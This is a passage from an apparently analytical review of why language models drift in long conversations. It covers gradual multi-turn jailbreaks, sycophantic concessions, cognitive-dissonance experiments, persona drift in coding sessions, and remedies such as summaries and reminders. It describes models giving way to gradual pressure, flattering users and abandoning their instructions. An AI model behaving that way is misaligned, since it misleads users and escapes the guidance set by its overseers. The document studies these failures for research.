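OpenAI has come closest to trying this in public. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to notice warning signs that emerge over a conversation, so that it can read an ordinary-looking request differently after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. In OpenAI's tests on long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The company still calls the problem a difficult, long-term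 challenge.

The previous autumn, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) had reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. A score of 95% cannot rise by half, so the tests in 2026 were presumably harder. Like Anthropic's revisions, this makes it hard to tell from published figures whether the gap is closing.

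Academic groups report successes on smaller models. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) expanded single requests into dialogues of one to ten turns and trained image-and-text models on them. In its example, the untrained model answered a request safely in one message but drifted into unsafe help when the same request was spread over four turns. The trained model kept declining the harmful details. The researchers report that training largely closed this gap without harming performance on single requests. *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to the paper on 400 requests with the same short title, treats a single request as a conversation of length one, so the same training method covers single requests and longer conversations. It also reports that the models stayed robust against a strong single-turn attacker.

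Other results suggest that long conversations in the training data are not strictly necessary. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) changed how reasoning models (models that write out intermediate thoughts before answering) structure those thoughts, then used a gradual attack to test whether the resulting safety generalised. The original models gave harmful responses in 52.5% of cases. Two existing safety methods reduced this to 32.5% and 22.5%, and the new one to 15%. The researchers say that their models identified the risk in the turns where the conversation began to shift towards harm. If better reasoning can do this, models may already have had the ability to recognise harm spread across turns but not applied it.

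OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related result for a model that works alone for long periods. The company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. The forgetting fits the dilution account, while the improvement from training fits the training-gap account. The two accounts are compatible if models lose track of early instructions because training didn't reward remembering them.

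As with activation capping and split-softmax, a remedy that works doesn't identify the cause, because training on long conversations could also strengthen the assistant persona or the model's attention to its system prompt. A better test would be to train on long conversations about one kind of harm, such as self-harm, and test on another, such as fraud. The improvement should carry over if the model learned to judge conversations as wholes, but not if it learned only what dangerous conversations about self-harm look like. OpenAI's unequal gains of 50% and 16% don't settle this, because the company worked on both areas at once. It describes extending the approach to biology and cyber safety as a future possibility.

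### Questions that have no refusal to learn

The account explains much less about opinions. In the conversation about lying to a friend, no message contains a request that a developer would train a model to refuse. A model that disagrees with the general claim in a fresh conversation is stating a view, whereas refusal training covers what models should decline to do.

The account also predicts the opposite of what happens in this case. It explains failures in which no single message contains the harm, so a model that judges each message alone accepts them all. But here the user's last message states the objectionable claim in full, and the model rejected the same message when it came first. A model that judged only the latest message would reject it again at the sixth turn. The model agrees only if the earlier turns influence it, yet according to the recognition version of the account, it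 gives them too little weight. The same objection applies to the shifts in moral and political opinion that Geng and colleagues measured by asking an identical question before and after a conversation.

Developers' tests can also miss changes that happen over a long conversation. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic checked political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach 150 topics from opposing sides. This shows whether the model treats both sides alike at the start of a conversation, but it wouldn't reveal a model that starts out balanced and comes to agree with the user after an hour of talking.

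Some evidence suggests that good behaviour on dangerous subjects doesn't stop a model from being too agreeable on ordinary ones. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic had newer models take over real conversations that older ones had handled. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of those about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, but changed course in only 10% of those where the concern was flattery and excessive agreement. The 10% figure looks worse than it is, because the company hadn't selected conversations that had gone wrong, and some may have needed no correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37%, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasised pushing back. Its testers sometimes found the pushback excessive.

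The account could also cover opinions if models learned to state their values mainly in answer to isolated questions. The remedy would then be to train them on long moral disagreements. But for each training conversation, the developer would have to decide whether the model should have changed its mind, which depends on how good the argument was. A harmful request split over four messages doesn't require this judgment, because the right response is the same as if the request had come in one message.

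## The account that the model stays consistent with its own concessions

When the user claims that lying to a friend is fine whenever it is for the friend's own good, the model has already excused two of her lies. On the consistency account, those two replies change its answer, because a model that has conceded a little is more likely to concede more. Psychologists have long reported the same pattern in people, which they call the *foot-in-the-door* effect.

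### A small favour before a large one

Freedman and Fraser tested the effect in their 1966 paper *Compliance without pressure*. In their first experiment, a caller telephoned housewives in California and asked some of them a few questions about the household products they used. Three days later the same caller asked whether five or six men could come to the house and spend two hours listing everything in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

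Two other groups help to explain the difference. Some women agreed to answer questions that the caller then never asked, and 33% of them accepted the visit. Others only heard a description of the caller's organisation, and 28% accepted. Friendly contact alone therefore did little, and doing the favour seems to have mattered more than promising it. Each group had 36 women, though, so the gap between 28% and 33% is only two people.

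In the second experiment, a visitor went door to door and asked each person either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different visitor asked these people, and others who had not been visited before, to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Of those with no earlier visit, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display the small safe-driving sign and nearly half of each of the other three groups, including people asked only to sign the petition about California's beauty.

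Signing a petition about scenery doesn't commit anyone to a view on road safety, so these people weren't just sticking to a position. The usual explanation is *self-perception*, the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do. According to Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, people who do something freely often adopt attitudes that match it. Someone who signs a petition may come to see herself as a person who helps good causes. Another chapter, Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Requests*, adds that a small favour can create trust in the person asking, or commitment to the cause. Trust in the person can't explain the lawn signs, because a stranger made the second request.

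The textbook on compliance also says that the technique often doubles or triples agreement, but a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found a weak effect overall. In nearly half of the studies that tested the technique strictly, the small request made no difference or lowered agreement.

According to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*, the technique uses a delay between the two requests and fails when the same person makes both. It did work in the telephone experiment, where the same caller made both requests, but that caller waited three days between them. A chatbot's user makes every request, usually within a few minutes. Even a model that copied human psychology perfectly might therefore show little of the effect in an ordinary conversation.

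### Whose words they are

For language models, this account has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a history of compliant replies makes another compliant reply the most likely continuation, regardless of who wrote the earlier ones. In the strong version, the model gives extra weight to replies it identifies as its own. Only the strong version resembles commitment in people, since a promise binds only the person who made it.

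A comparison of probabilities separates the two. Let x be the user's latest question, r the compliant replies earlier in the context, and y a further concession. The effect of authorship is

p(y | x, r, own) − p(y | x, r, other)

where *own* means that the context presents r as the model's replies, and *other* means that it credits the same words to someone else. The weak version predicts a difference of zero, although both probabilities should be higher than they would be without r. The strong version predicts a positive difference.

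A model's earlier replies are only text in its context, so a reply is "its own" only in the sense that the context presents it that way. This makes the strong version of this account easier to test in a model than in a person, because an experimenter can change a reply's apparent author without changing its words.

The weak version is hard to distinguish from in-context learning of a persona. In both, the model reads a run of agreeable replies and produces another one. The strong version also overlaps with the persona account, because a reply in the assistant's turn is stronger evidence about the assistant's character than a stranger's words are. To support only the strong version, an experiment would have to use replies that reveal nothing about their writer's character.

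### One letter, credited to two different authors

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, answering only "a" or "b". Such an answer reveals very little about the model. A second message then reported the advice of another language model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no visible answer, along with that adviser's stated accuracy. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy. The model then answered again.

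In half of the conditions, the conversation included the model's first answer. In the other half, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". They recorded the first answer in both cases, so they could count how often the model changed its answer even when the first one was hidden. Each of 2,000 questions appeared once in every condition.

The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. Some changes are expected because a model that chooses words partly at random will sometimes answer differently when asked again, especially if it was unsure. When the first answer was visible and the adviser gave no answer, the model never changed its mind.

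Kumaran and colleagues then repeated the experiment, this time saying that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the original.

| | Presented as the model's own answer | Credited to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Answer shown | 13.1% | 33.2% |

The model changed its answer 19.4 percentage points less often when it saw its own answer. When it saw the same kind of answer from another model, it changed 1.9 points more often, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The strong version predicts this result, but the weak version has trouble explaining it, because it predicts that any answer in the context makes the same answer more likely, whoever gave it.

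The comparison is flawed because only the message that credited the answer to another model included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. Some of the difference could come from the warning rather than from authorship.

Two further experiments tested other explanations. One was that the model might have been copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was still reading the question. The other explanation was that models may rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. The researchers invented cities and put all 400 latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the evidence for it were both in the context. The effect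 was about as large as before.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early reasoning model from OpenAI) also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible. Kumaran and colleagues did not report the test that attributed the first answer to a different author for these models, so the evidence on authorship comes from one model.

### Easily moved and hard to move

The same experiment also showed a bias in the opposite direction. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence with that of an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule. When an adviser disagreed and the model couldn't see its own answer, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, whereas it moved about the right amount when the adviser agreed.

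Suppose the model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should become

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.56

which is a fall of 0.19, and it should keep its answer. If it moves 2.58 times as far, its confidence drops to about 0.27 and it switches. With its own answer in view, it still moves about twice as far as it should, but seeing the answer also adds about 0.21 to its confidence. It ends at roughly 0.59, close to the correct figure. Applying averages to a single case is rough, but the counts agree with it. Faced with an adviser who disagreed, Gemma 3 12B switched 85.0% of the time when its answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible.

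The two biases don't always cancel. When GPT-4o received no advice, showing it its first answer cut changes of mind from 35.2% to 0.7%. But consistency gave it almost no protection when the adviser disagreed. GPT-4o then switched 83.8% of the time with its first answer in view, compared with 87.9% without it.

These results imply that a model's own replies can either help or hinder gradual pressure. Each reply supports whatever position it contains, so a refusal should make the next refusal more likely, as the persona account also predicts.

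However, the latitude experiment only shows a model keeping to an answer it has already given. The consistency account also requires the model to move from excusing a lie about a scarf to excusing lies in general. A model can consistently excuse the first without excusing the second, so the account needs something like Bem's self-perception, in which a small act changes a broader attitude.

### Essays for and against Putin

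Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for a change of this kind in *Kernels of Selfhood*, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They adapted a classic experiment on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. A person who writes an essay against her own view often moves towards what she wrote, but mainly if she believes she chose to write it. If she was ordered to write it, she can explain the essay by the order.

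GPT-4o wrote essays praising or criticising Vladimir Putin, and control essays about the normal distribution. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked the model to rate Putin on four questions, such as the quality of his leadership. They told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. In a first study of 150 essays, the ratings moved strongly toward the view the model had just argued.

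A second study of 900 essays varied how much choice GPT-4o appeared to have. In some conditions, the researchers told it that it could freely choose which essay to write, although one kind would be more useful to them. In the others, they told it which essay to write. The table shows how far the ratings moved from the control ratings, in standard deviations.

| Essay | Ordered | Apparently chosen |
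|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Apparent choice increased the movement by about a third in both directions. Lehr and colleagues had expected no difference, reasoning that a machine has no sense of itself as an agent. To check whether the model had simply written better essays when it was free to choose, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. Controlling for the ratings didn't reduce the effect. They concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, but left open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

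The table also shows that about three quarters of the movement happened when the model was following orders. Lehr and colleagues point out that people who write under orders usually change their views little. They suggest that part of the shift is a "context window effect", in which a favourable text makes favourable words more likely afterwards. This is the weak version of the consistency account, and on these figures it explains most of the shift.

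In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues argue that the weak version of this account is enough to explain the results. They report that an essay's slant changed ChatGPT-4o's ratings whoever had written the essay, so the model was responding to the essay's content, not to having written it. They attribute the effect of choice to models' tendency to react strongly to prompt details that seem irrelevant. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate this evidence, and that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, never that it is sentient.

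The two sides are arguing about different parts of the result. If an essay by another writer has the same effect, that explains the large shift that occurs under orders. It doesn't explain the extra third, because the instruction to ignore the essay and the questions about Putin were identical whether or not the model had a choice. General sensitivity to wording could make the two prompts produce different results, but it doesn't explain why the difference strengthens praise after a favourable essay and criticism after an unfavourable one.

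The persona account does explain why choice would matter. Someone who chooses to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone whose boss ordered the praise, so a model inferring the assistant's character should move further after an essay the assistant chose to write. Marks and colleagues made the same point about insecure code, which is weak evidence about its writer if the user asked for it. On this reading, GPT-4o is sensitive to choice because it infers an author's character as any reader would, which requires neither discomfort nor a self.

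Bem similarly thought that people learn about themselves as an observer would. The strong version and the persona account are therefore nearly the same here. To tell them apart, a researcher could give GPT-4o an essay by another writer who had chosen the topic freely. If the model reacted just as strongly to that writer's choice, it would be judging Putin by the writer's sincerity rather than staying consistent with itself.

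### Telling a model that it has already agreed

A user can also simply claim that the model conceded earlier. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) included this among 13 kinds of pressure in its study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Eight recent models, with their reasoning switched off, answered 200 questions on topics ranging from the boiling point of water to abortion policy. The user then pushed a wrong answer or a particular opinion three times, in fixed wording.

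In the plain condition, the user only repeated the claim. In the others, the user added one sentence before each push, and might cite expertise, describe a mood or appeal to popular opinion. In one version, the user falsely claimed that the model had agreed earlier in the conversation and asked why it was now backing down. Two other models judged whether the final reply endorsed what the user wanted, and the researchers excluded conversations in which the model had endorsed it from the start.

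Plain repetition succeeded in 214 of 1,430 conversations (15.0%), and the false claim of agreement in 188 of 1,430 (13.1%). If the conversations were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so the safest conclusion is that the claim added nothing. A similar condition, in which the user spoke as though the user and the model had already settled the question, did worse, at 10.4%. The most effective addition was the claim that everyone else agreed, at 17.4%.

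This counts against the idea that a user can create commitment just by asserting it, but it is weaker evidence about real concessions. The user first made the false claim in their second message, after only one question and one answer, and the model could see from its answer that it hadn't agreed. A model that gave great weight to its own words would have had good reason to trust that answer over the user's claim.

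The pooled percentages also combine kinds of question with very different results. The eight models gave up established facts in 1.3% of conversations but endorsed the user's preferred option in 77.0% of conversations about personal choices, such as how to handle a tiring friend. Yang and colleagues don't break down the false-agreement figure by type of question, so the average could easily hide a small effect on moral or personal questions, where a model has no fact to check.

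The timing of the concessions is more informative. Of the conversations that ended in agreement, the model first agreed at the first push in 84.0%, at the second in 9.3% and at the third in 6.6%. This pattern would appear if models stayed consistent with their first response to pressure, whether they had agreed or refused. It would also appear without any such effect if models differed in how easily they give way on each question, because those that yield easily would do so at once.

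The models' real concessions constrained their later answers only weakly. In the eleven conditions where the user's mood did not change, models endorsed the claim on the second or third turn in 2,343 conversations. By the fourth turn they had dropped it in 449 of these, about a fifth, although the user was still pushing. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 10 of 261 cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 115 of 304. A strong tendency towards consistency, together with the continued pressure, should have made such reversals rare in every model. Models kept to the concession in most of the other conversations, but the pressure alone could explain that.

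### Why removing the labels made little difference

Kumaran and colleagues found that authorship had a very large effect, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the labels that marked the model's turns, almost nothing changed inside Llama 3 8B or its defended copy. The two studies differ in several ways, each of which could explain part of the disagreement.

Model size is the least promising explanation. Gemma 3 12B is only 50% larger than Llama 3 8B, and much larger models also tended to keep a visible answer. But the two models come from different developers and generations, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of authorship can vary greatly between models.

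The difference in what the studies measured probably matters more. Kumaran and colleagues counted how often a model kept its answer when it was free to change it, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how strongly an existing reply registered as harmful inside the model. Authorship could affect what a model says without affecting whether a finished text registers as harmful. The models' behaviour also changed little without the labels, but a modest effect of authorship would be hard to detect in only five conversations.

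The two manipulations also differ in what they reveal about who wrote the answer. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that someone else had written it. Removing the labels only leaves the author unstated, and it is still fairly obvious who is who when one party makes requests and the other fulfils them in a chatbot's style. A model could treat the unlabelled replies as its own because they read like its own.

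The difference between the tasks is the most useful explanation for the conflicting results. The single letter "b" contains no argument or detail, so a model has very little reason to be influenced by it if another model wrote it. The conversations in the jailbreak study contained whole replies, which give the next reply plenty to build on whoever wrote them. The same is true of an essay praising Putin, which fits the finding by Cummins and colleagues that the essay's slant moves GPT-4o regardless of the author. On this reading, both versions of the consistency account are right about different replies, because authorship matters most for a bare verdict and content matters most for a long, detailed answer.

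Spreading out the pressure moved Qwen 3.5 4B even when its context contained no concessions, so gradual pressure can work without them. At most, a model's own concessions add to an effect that has other causes.

In the conversation about lying to a friend, the model's two concessions are closer to bare verdicts. It calls one lie a small kindness and the other harmless, and says little else. If the explanation based on the task is correct, it should matter whether these replies are credited to the model. A researcher could keep the user's three messages but present both verdicts as the opinions of a different chatbot, then repeat the comparison with the verdicts lengthened into full defences of each lie. Crediting the replies to another chatbot should make the model less likely to accept the general claim at the sixth turn when they are short verdicts, and should make much less difference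 when they are full defences.

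## What brings a shifted model back

A developer whose model has drifted during a conversation has three easy remedies: replacing the history with a shorter version, repeating the original instructions, or deleting the model's earlier replies. Explanations of drift differ on which should work.

| Account | Shorten or summarise the history | Repeat the instructions | Delete the model's concessions |
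|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Helps if evidence about the new character disappears | Helps, as fresh evidence for the old character | Helps partly, because the user's messages remain |
| Dilution | Helps, because the system prompt regains its share | Helps, then wears off as text accumulates | Helps only by shortening the context |
| Training-gap | Helps if what remains resembles an isolated request | Helps little | Helps little |
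| Consistency | Helps only if the summary omits the concessions | Helps little | Helps most |

A remedy's success is weak evidence about what caused the shift, as with activation capping and split-softmax. A failed remedy can be more informative, because if the shift remains after someone removes its supposed cause, that cause isn't what sustains it.

### A coding session of 9,643 steps

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, tested summaries and reminders on models that had drifted without anyone pressing them. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly software work, with the coding agents Claude Code or Codex CLI. Their main comparison used one Claude Code session of 9,643 steps, counting every message to or from the agent. They cut it at 12 positions between steps 100 and 8,800 and gave the text before each cut to 23 models from 10 organisations.

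Each model then answered a few questions unrelated to the work in hand, such as what its favourite programming language was. The researchers discarded the answers afterwards, so no question could influence a later one. An ordinary assistant tends to reply that it has no preferences, while a drifted one picks Python and explains why. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without knowing which text had come before them. The measure of drift was

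gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

where the filler was meaningless text with the same length and turn structure. Any effect of length alone therefore cancels out.

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 positions, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted which models drifted. In tests on other sessions in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20 and GPT-6 Astra had a gap of +0.01.

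The onset also varied. In the first 1,500 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step (+0.68). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had barely drifted at step 5 (+0.04) but reached +0.68 by step 25. Haiku 4.5 drifted by step 5, and Opus 4.1 never did. Across all 57 sessions, drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. The main analysis used a fixed-length window of each session, which could have hidden slow growth, but a rerun with the full text showed no growth either.

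The gap appears within 25 steps and then stays level, which doesn't look like the effect of a prompt slowly losing its share of attention. Sessions from unrelated projects moved models about as much as the real session did, so the cause seems to be the kind of text rather than any particular history.

The study measured the models' manner and included no moral questions. Even the measured size of the change depended on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap over the 57 sessions was +0.165 with the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to +0.166. All five judges' scores showed more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

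### A history the model did not write

Ding and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the main session, so the experiment shows how the other 22 models respond to a history that another model produced. Some of the drift may be imitation of Claude's chatty style, since Claude Code sessions caused roughly twice as much drift as Codex CLI sessions in the same model.

The design also removes the feedback that the persona and consistency accounts rely on, because the history was fixed and never included each model's own answers. The transcript did appear in the assistant's turns, and such a label strongly affected whether Gemma 3 12B kept its own one-letter answer. But a model might detect that long passages of prose don't read like its own.

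The result seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that coding conversations kept models near the assistant end of their axis. The longer sessions can't explain the difference, because several models drifted within a few steps, but the different measures probably can. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end, the activations moved as intended but the judge's scores did not recover, so a model's position on the axis is evidently not the same thing as its willingness to name a favourite language.

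### Replacing the history with a summary

Coding agents often fill their context. The usual solution is *compaction*, which *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes as pausing the agent, having a language model summarise the history, and continuing from the summary. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the new context holds the fixed prompt, the summary and the latest exchange word for word.

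If attention were spread evenly across tokens, compacting a context from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 would increase the system prompt's share tenfold, so the dilution account predicts at least a partial recovery.

Ding and colleagues found no reliable recovery after compaction. Over the first five compactions in the main session, drift in four Claude models rose about as often as it fell. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the gap shrank by an average of 0.03, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019.

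This is weaker evidence against length as the cause than it first appears. In the main session, the first measurement after each compaction came 100 steps later. Sonnet 4.6 had originally drifted within 25 steps, so it could have reset completely and drifted again before it was measured. The larger analysis used Claude Sonnet 5, whose average gap was only 0.165, and the interval is consistent with compaction removing nearly half of that gap.

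A summary can also preserve the drift. The summarising model selects what to keep, and each summary feeds into the next. In the conversation about lying to a friend, a summary might record that the assistant accepts lies told for a friend's good, turning two small verdicts into the general claim that the model rejects in a fresh conversation. In the earlier odds calculation, a summary that kept all the evidence from the ten turns would leave the compliant persona's probability at about 50%, while one that kept half of it, measured on the logarithmic scale, would reduce the probability to 3%.

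*Governance Decay* (2026) points out that compaction can also do harm, because the summary may delete a standing rule that dilution would only have weakened. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) similarly describes a system-level persona as a robust anchor, and says that once an agent loses it, the agent's identity depends on later interaction. A compaction that keeps the system prompt but drops instructions given halfway through could make the model follow the system prompt better and the dropped instructions worse.

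### One short reminder

The other remedy was a short exchange of about 78 tokens, placed between the session and the question. One user message stated that the model was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user. Another demonstrated answering a request with a single bare command. The table gives the four Claude models' average scores over the 12 positions, both with this exchange and with the same identity statement in the system prompt instead.

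| Model | After filler | After the session | Session, statement in system prompt | Session, short reminder at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.50 | 2.77 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.73 | 2.88 |

The reminder brought nearly every model close to the top of the scale, but "restored" overstates the effect. Opus 4.1 had not drifted, yet it rose by almost two points, and Sonnet 4.5 ended far above the score it had after filler. The reminder more or less contained instructions for answering a question about the models' favourite language.

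Part of the reminder's effect came from inserting any tidy exchange at that point. In a test on Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 with nothing inserted and 2.91 with the reminder. With dummy exchanges of the same shape, about topics such as unit conversion, averages ranged from 1.90 to 2.16. Giving the reminder's instructions both before the session and just before the question produced an average of 2.99. Repeating the user's original goal word for word helped at first, but the benefit faded, though that goal described the task and not the assistant's manner.

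Both the dilution account and the persona account can explain why a reminder works. It puts the instruction back where the model gives it more weight, and it is also strong new evidence about who is replying. If dilution is the problem, the reminder's effect should weaken as more text follows it, whatever that text is about. On the persona account, the effect should weaken only when the later text is evidence for a different character.

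Sonnet 4.5 still gave fully assistant-like answers after 20 routine exchanges, and Sonnet 5 stayed near the top of the scale when the reminder was up to about 100 messages back. This favours the persona account, although some weakening may not show in a score already at its maximum. The system-prompt column also favours it, because the statement at the start still raised every model's score by more than a point with the whole session text after it. Placing the reminder late added another 0.15 to 0.43. Dilution may explain this small difference, but the late version also included the demonstration.

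### Drift that settles at a level

If drift levels off by itself, a reminder has less work to do. *Drift No More?* gives a mathematical model of this, using the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one model's probabilities for the next word are from another's, which is zero when they are identical. The researchers compared each model with GPT-4.1, which they also reminded of the original goal. They assumed that the gap D changes from one turn to the next by

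Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is a systematic push that depends on the current gap, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g pulls a large gap down and a small one up, the gap settles around a level D\*.

To estimate that level, they fitted a straight line, change = a + bD, and found where the change is zero, at D\* = −a/b. In a task where the user kept asking for a looser style than the original instructions allowed, Llama 3.1 8B had a = 29.2 and b = −1.43, so its level was about 20.4. Reminders lowered this to 17.6 but raised Llama 3.1 70B's level from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

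The fitted slopes are weak evidence for a force that pulls drift back. When the slope b is −1, the next gap is the constant a plus noise, whatever the current gap. Independent readings scattered around an average would also give a slope of −1, and Llama 3.1 70B's was −1.05. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that each departure from the level changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn instead of shrinking. The estimates are also rough, because an eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes.

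The paper's other test had models play airline and shop customers with fixed goals. Repeating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's rating from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Drift sometimes resumed after the reminder. This suggests that drift needn't grow without limit in a short conversation, and that restating the goal helps somewhat.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, which used longer conversations, the drift had not settled by the end. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD for 28 turns, and judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers compared several corrections over 1,200 conversations:

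- Repeating the full persona description slowed the decline by 35% to 38%.
- A general reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%.
- A note from a monitoring model, naming the behaviour that had gone missing or become excessive, slowed it by 87%.

The software removed each correction after a single reply, so the drift that followed doesn't show how quickly a reminder loses its effect. Repeating the full description three times on a fixed schedule had limited success. The final score was 13.2, half the starting value, even though the description came right before one of the two replies that the judges rated. Dilution can't easily explain that score, because the description was as close to that reply as it could be. The rest of the conversation must still have been moving the model away from its instructions. The note perhaps worked best because it told the model how its recent replies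 had gone wrong, which the original instructions didn't.

### Deleting the model's own replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested the remaining remedy, removing the model's earlier replies, on real chat logs. An automated judge flagged 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies (14.3%) for wrongly carrying over something from an earlier reply. In one of the paper's examples, a model kept a setting from earlier code after the user had asked for a different method, which introduced a bug. When the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with filler of the same length and left the user's messages alone, the problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested.

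So the length of the context didn't cause these errors. The clean sweep is less impressive than it looks, however, because a model can't repeat a false claim that is no longer there. A separate test on mathematics problems, which a simulated user revealed piece by piece, is more useful. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers left out the model's earlier replies, many of which had guessed at missing details. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) writes the general pattern as

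p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

where U is everything the user has said and A is the model's own earlier replies. An early misreading stays in the context and keeps drawing the model back, even after the user has supplied enough to correct it.

The consistency account predicts this, but the persona account predicts some recovery too, because deleting a reply also deletes evidence about the character that wrote it. The results also concern mistakes and habits of style rather than values. A model may drop a wrong assumption about a maths problem more readily than a moral position, since the user's arguments for that position are still in the context.

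Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of the model's replies often led to answers at least as good as those from the full text. A researcher could try something similar with the conversation about lying to a friend. Before the user's third message, they could delete the model's two verdicts, replace them with equally short neutral replies, or leave them in and repeat the instruction to be frank. If deleting and replacing the verdicts worked equally well and repeating the instruction did nothing, the model's concessions would be the likely cause of the shift. If only the repeated instruction worked, the cause could be either a faded prompt or a weakened persona. To separate those, the researcher could follow the same instruction with a much longer conversation that applied no pressure, and see whether the instruction lost its effect.

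## Whether the order of the steps matters, and what each account predicts

Deleting a concession or adding a reminder changes what is in the context, so a test of gradualness itself has to keep the same sentences and change only their arrangement. The user who argued about lying to a friend could mention the party before the scarf, open with the general claim, or put everything into one message. If the model's final opinion is the same each time, it depends on what she said, and presenting it in steps had no effect.

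Order makes no difference to a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a law for how models depart from this. Two messages in favour of the same answer move the model by

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + aΔ₁

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts that the first and second messages would each cause alone, and a is a number that the researchers fit to the data. A perfect reasoner has an a of 0. In the cases they measured a is negative, so two agreeing messages achieve less than the sum of their separate effects.

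Suppose that a is −0.2, and that a mild argument moves the model by 1 unit and a strong one by 3. The total is 4 − (0.2 × 1) = 3.8 with the mild argument first and 4 − (0.2 × 3) = 3.4 with the strong one first. These numbers are invented, but under this law a series that ends with its strongest argument always moves the model somewhat more than the same series in reverse.

### Splitting and merging an argument

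Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, tested a simple version of this on political opinions. Four models rated 62 statements from the Political Compass, a questionnaire on topics such as abortion and welfare, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). GPT-4 had written one argument for and one against each statement. The models either received an argument in the same message as the question or answered first and read the argument afterwards. The table gives the results for arguments against the statements.

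| Model | Size of shift, one message | Size of shift, after first answer | Final rating, one message | Final rating, after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 0.83 | 0.96 | −1.04 | −1.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.84 | 1.06 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
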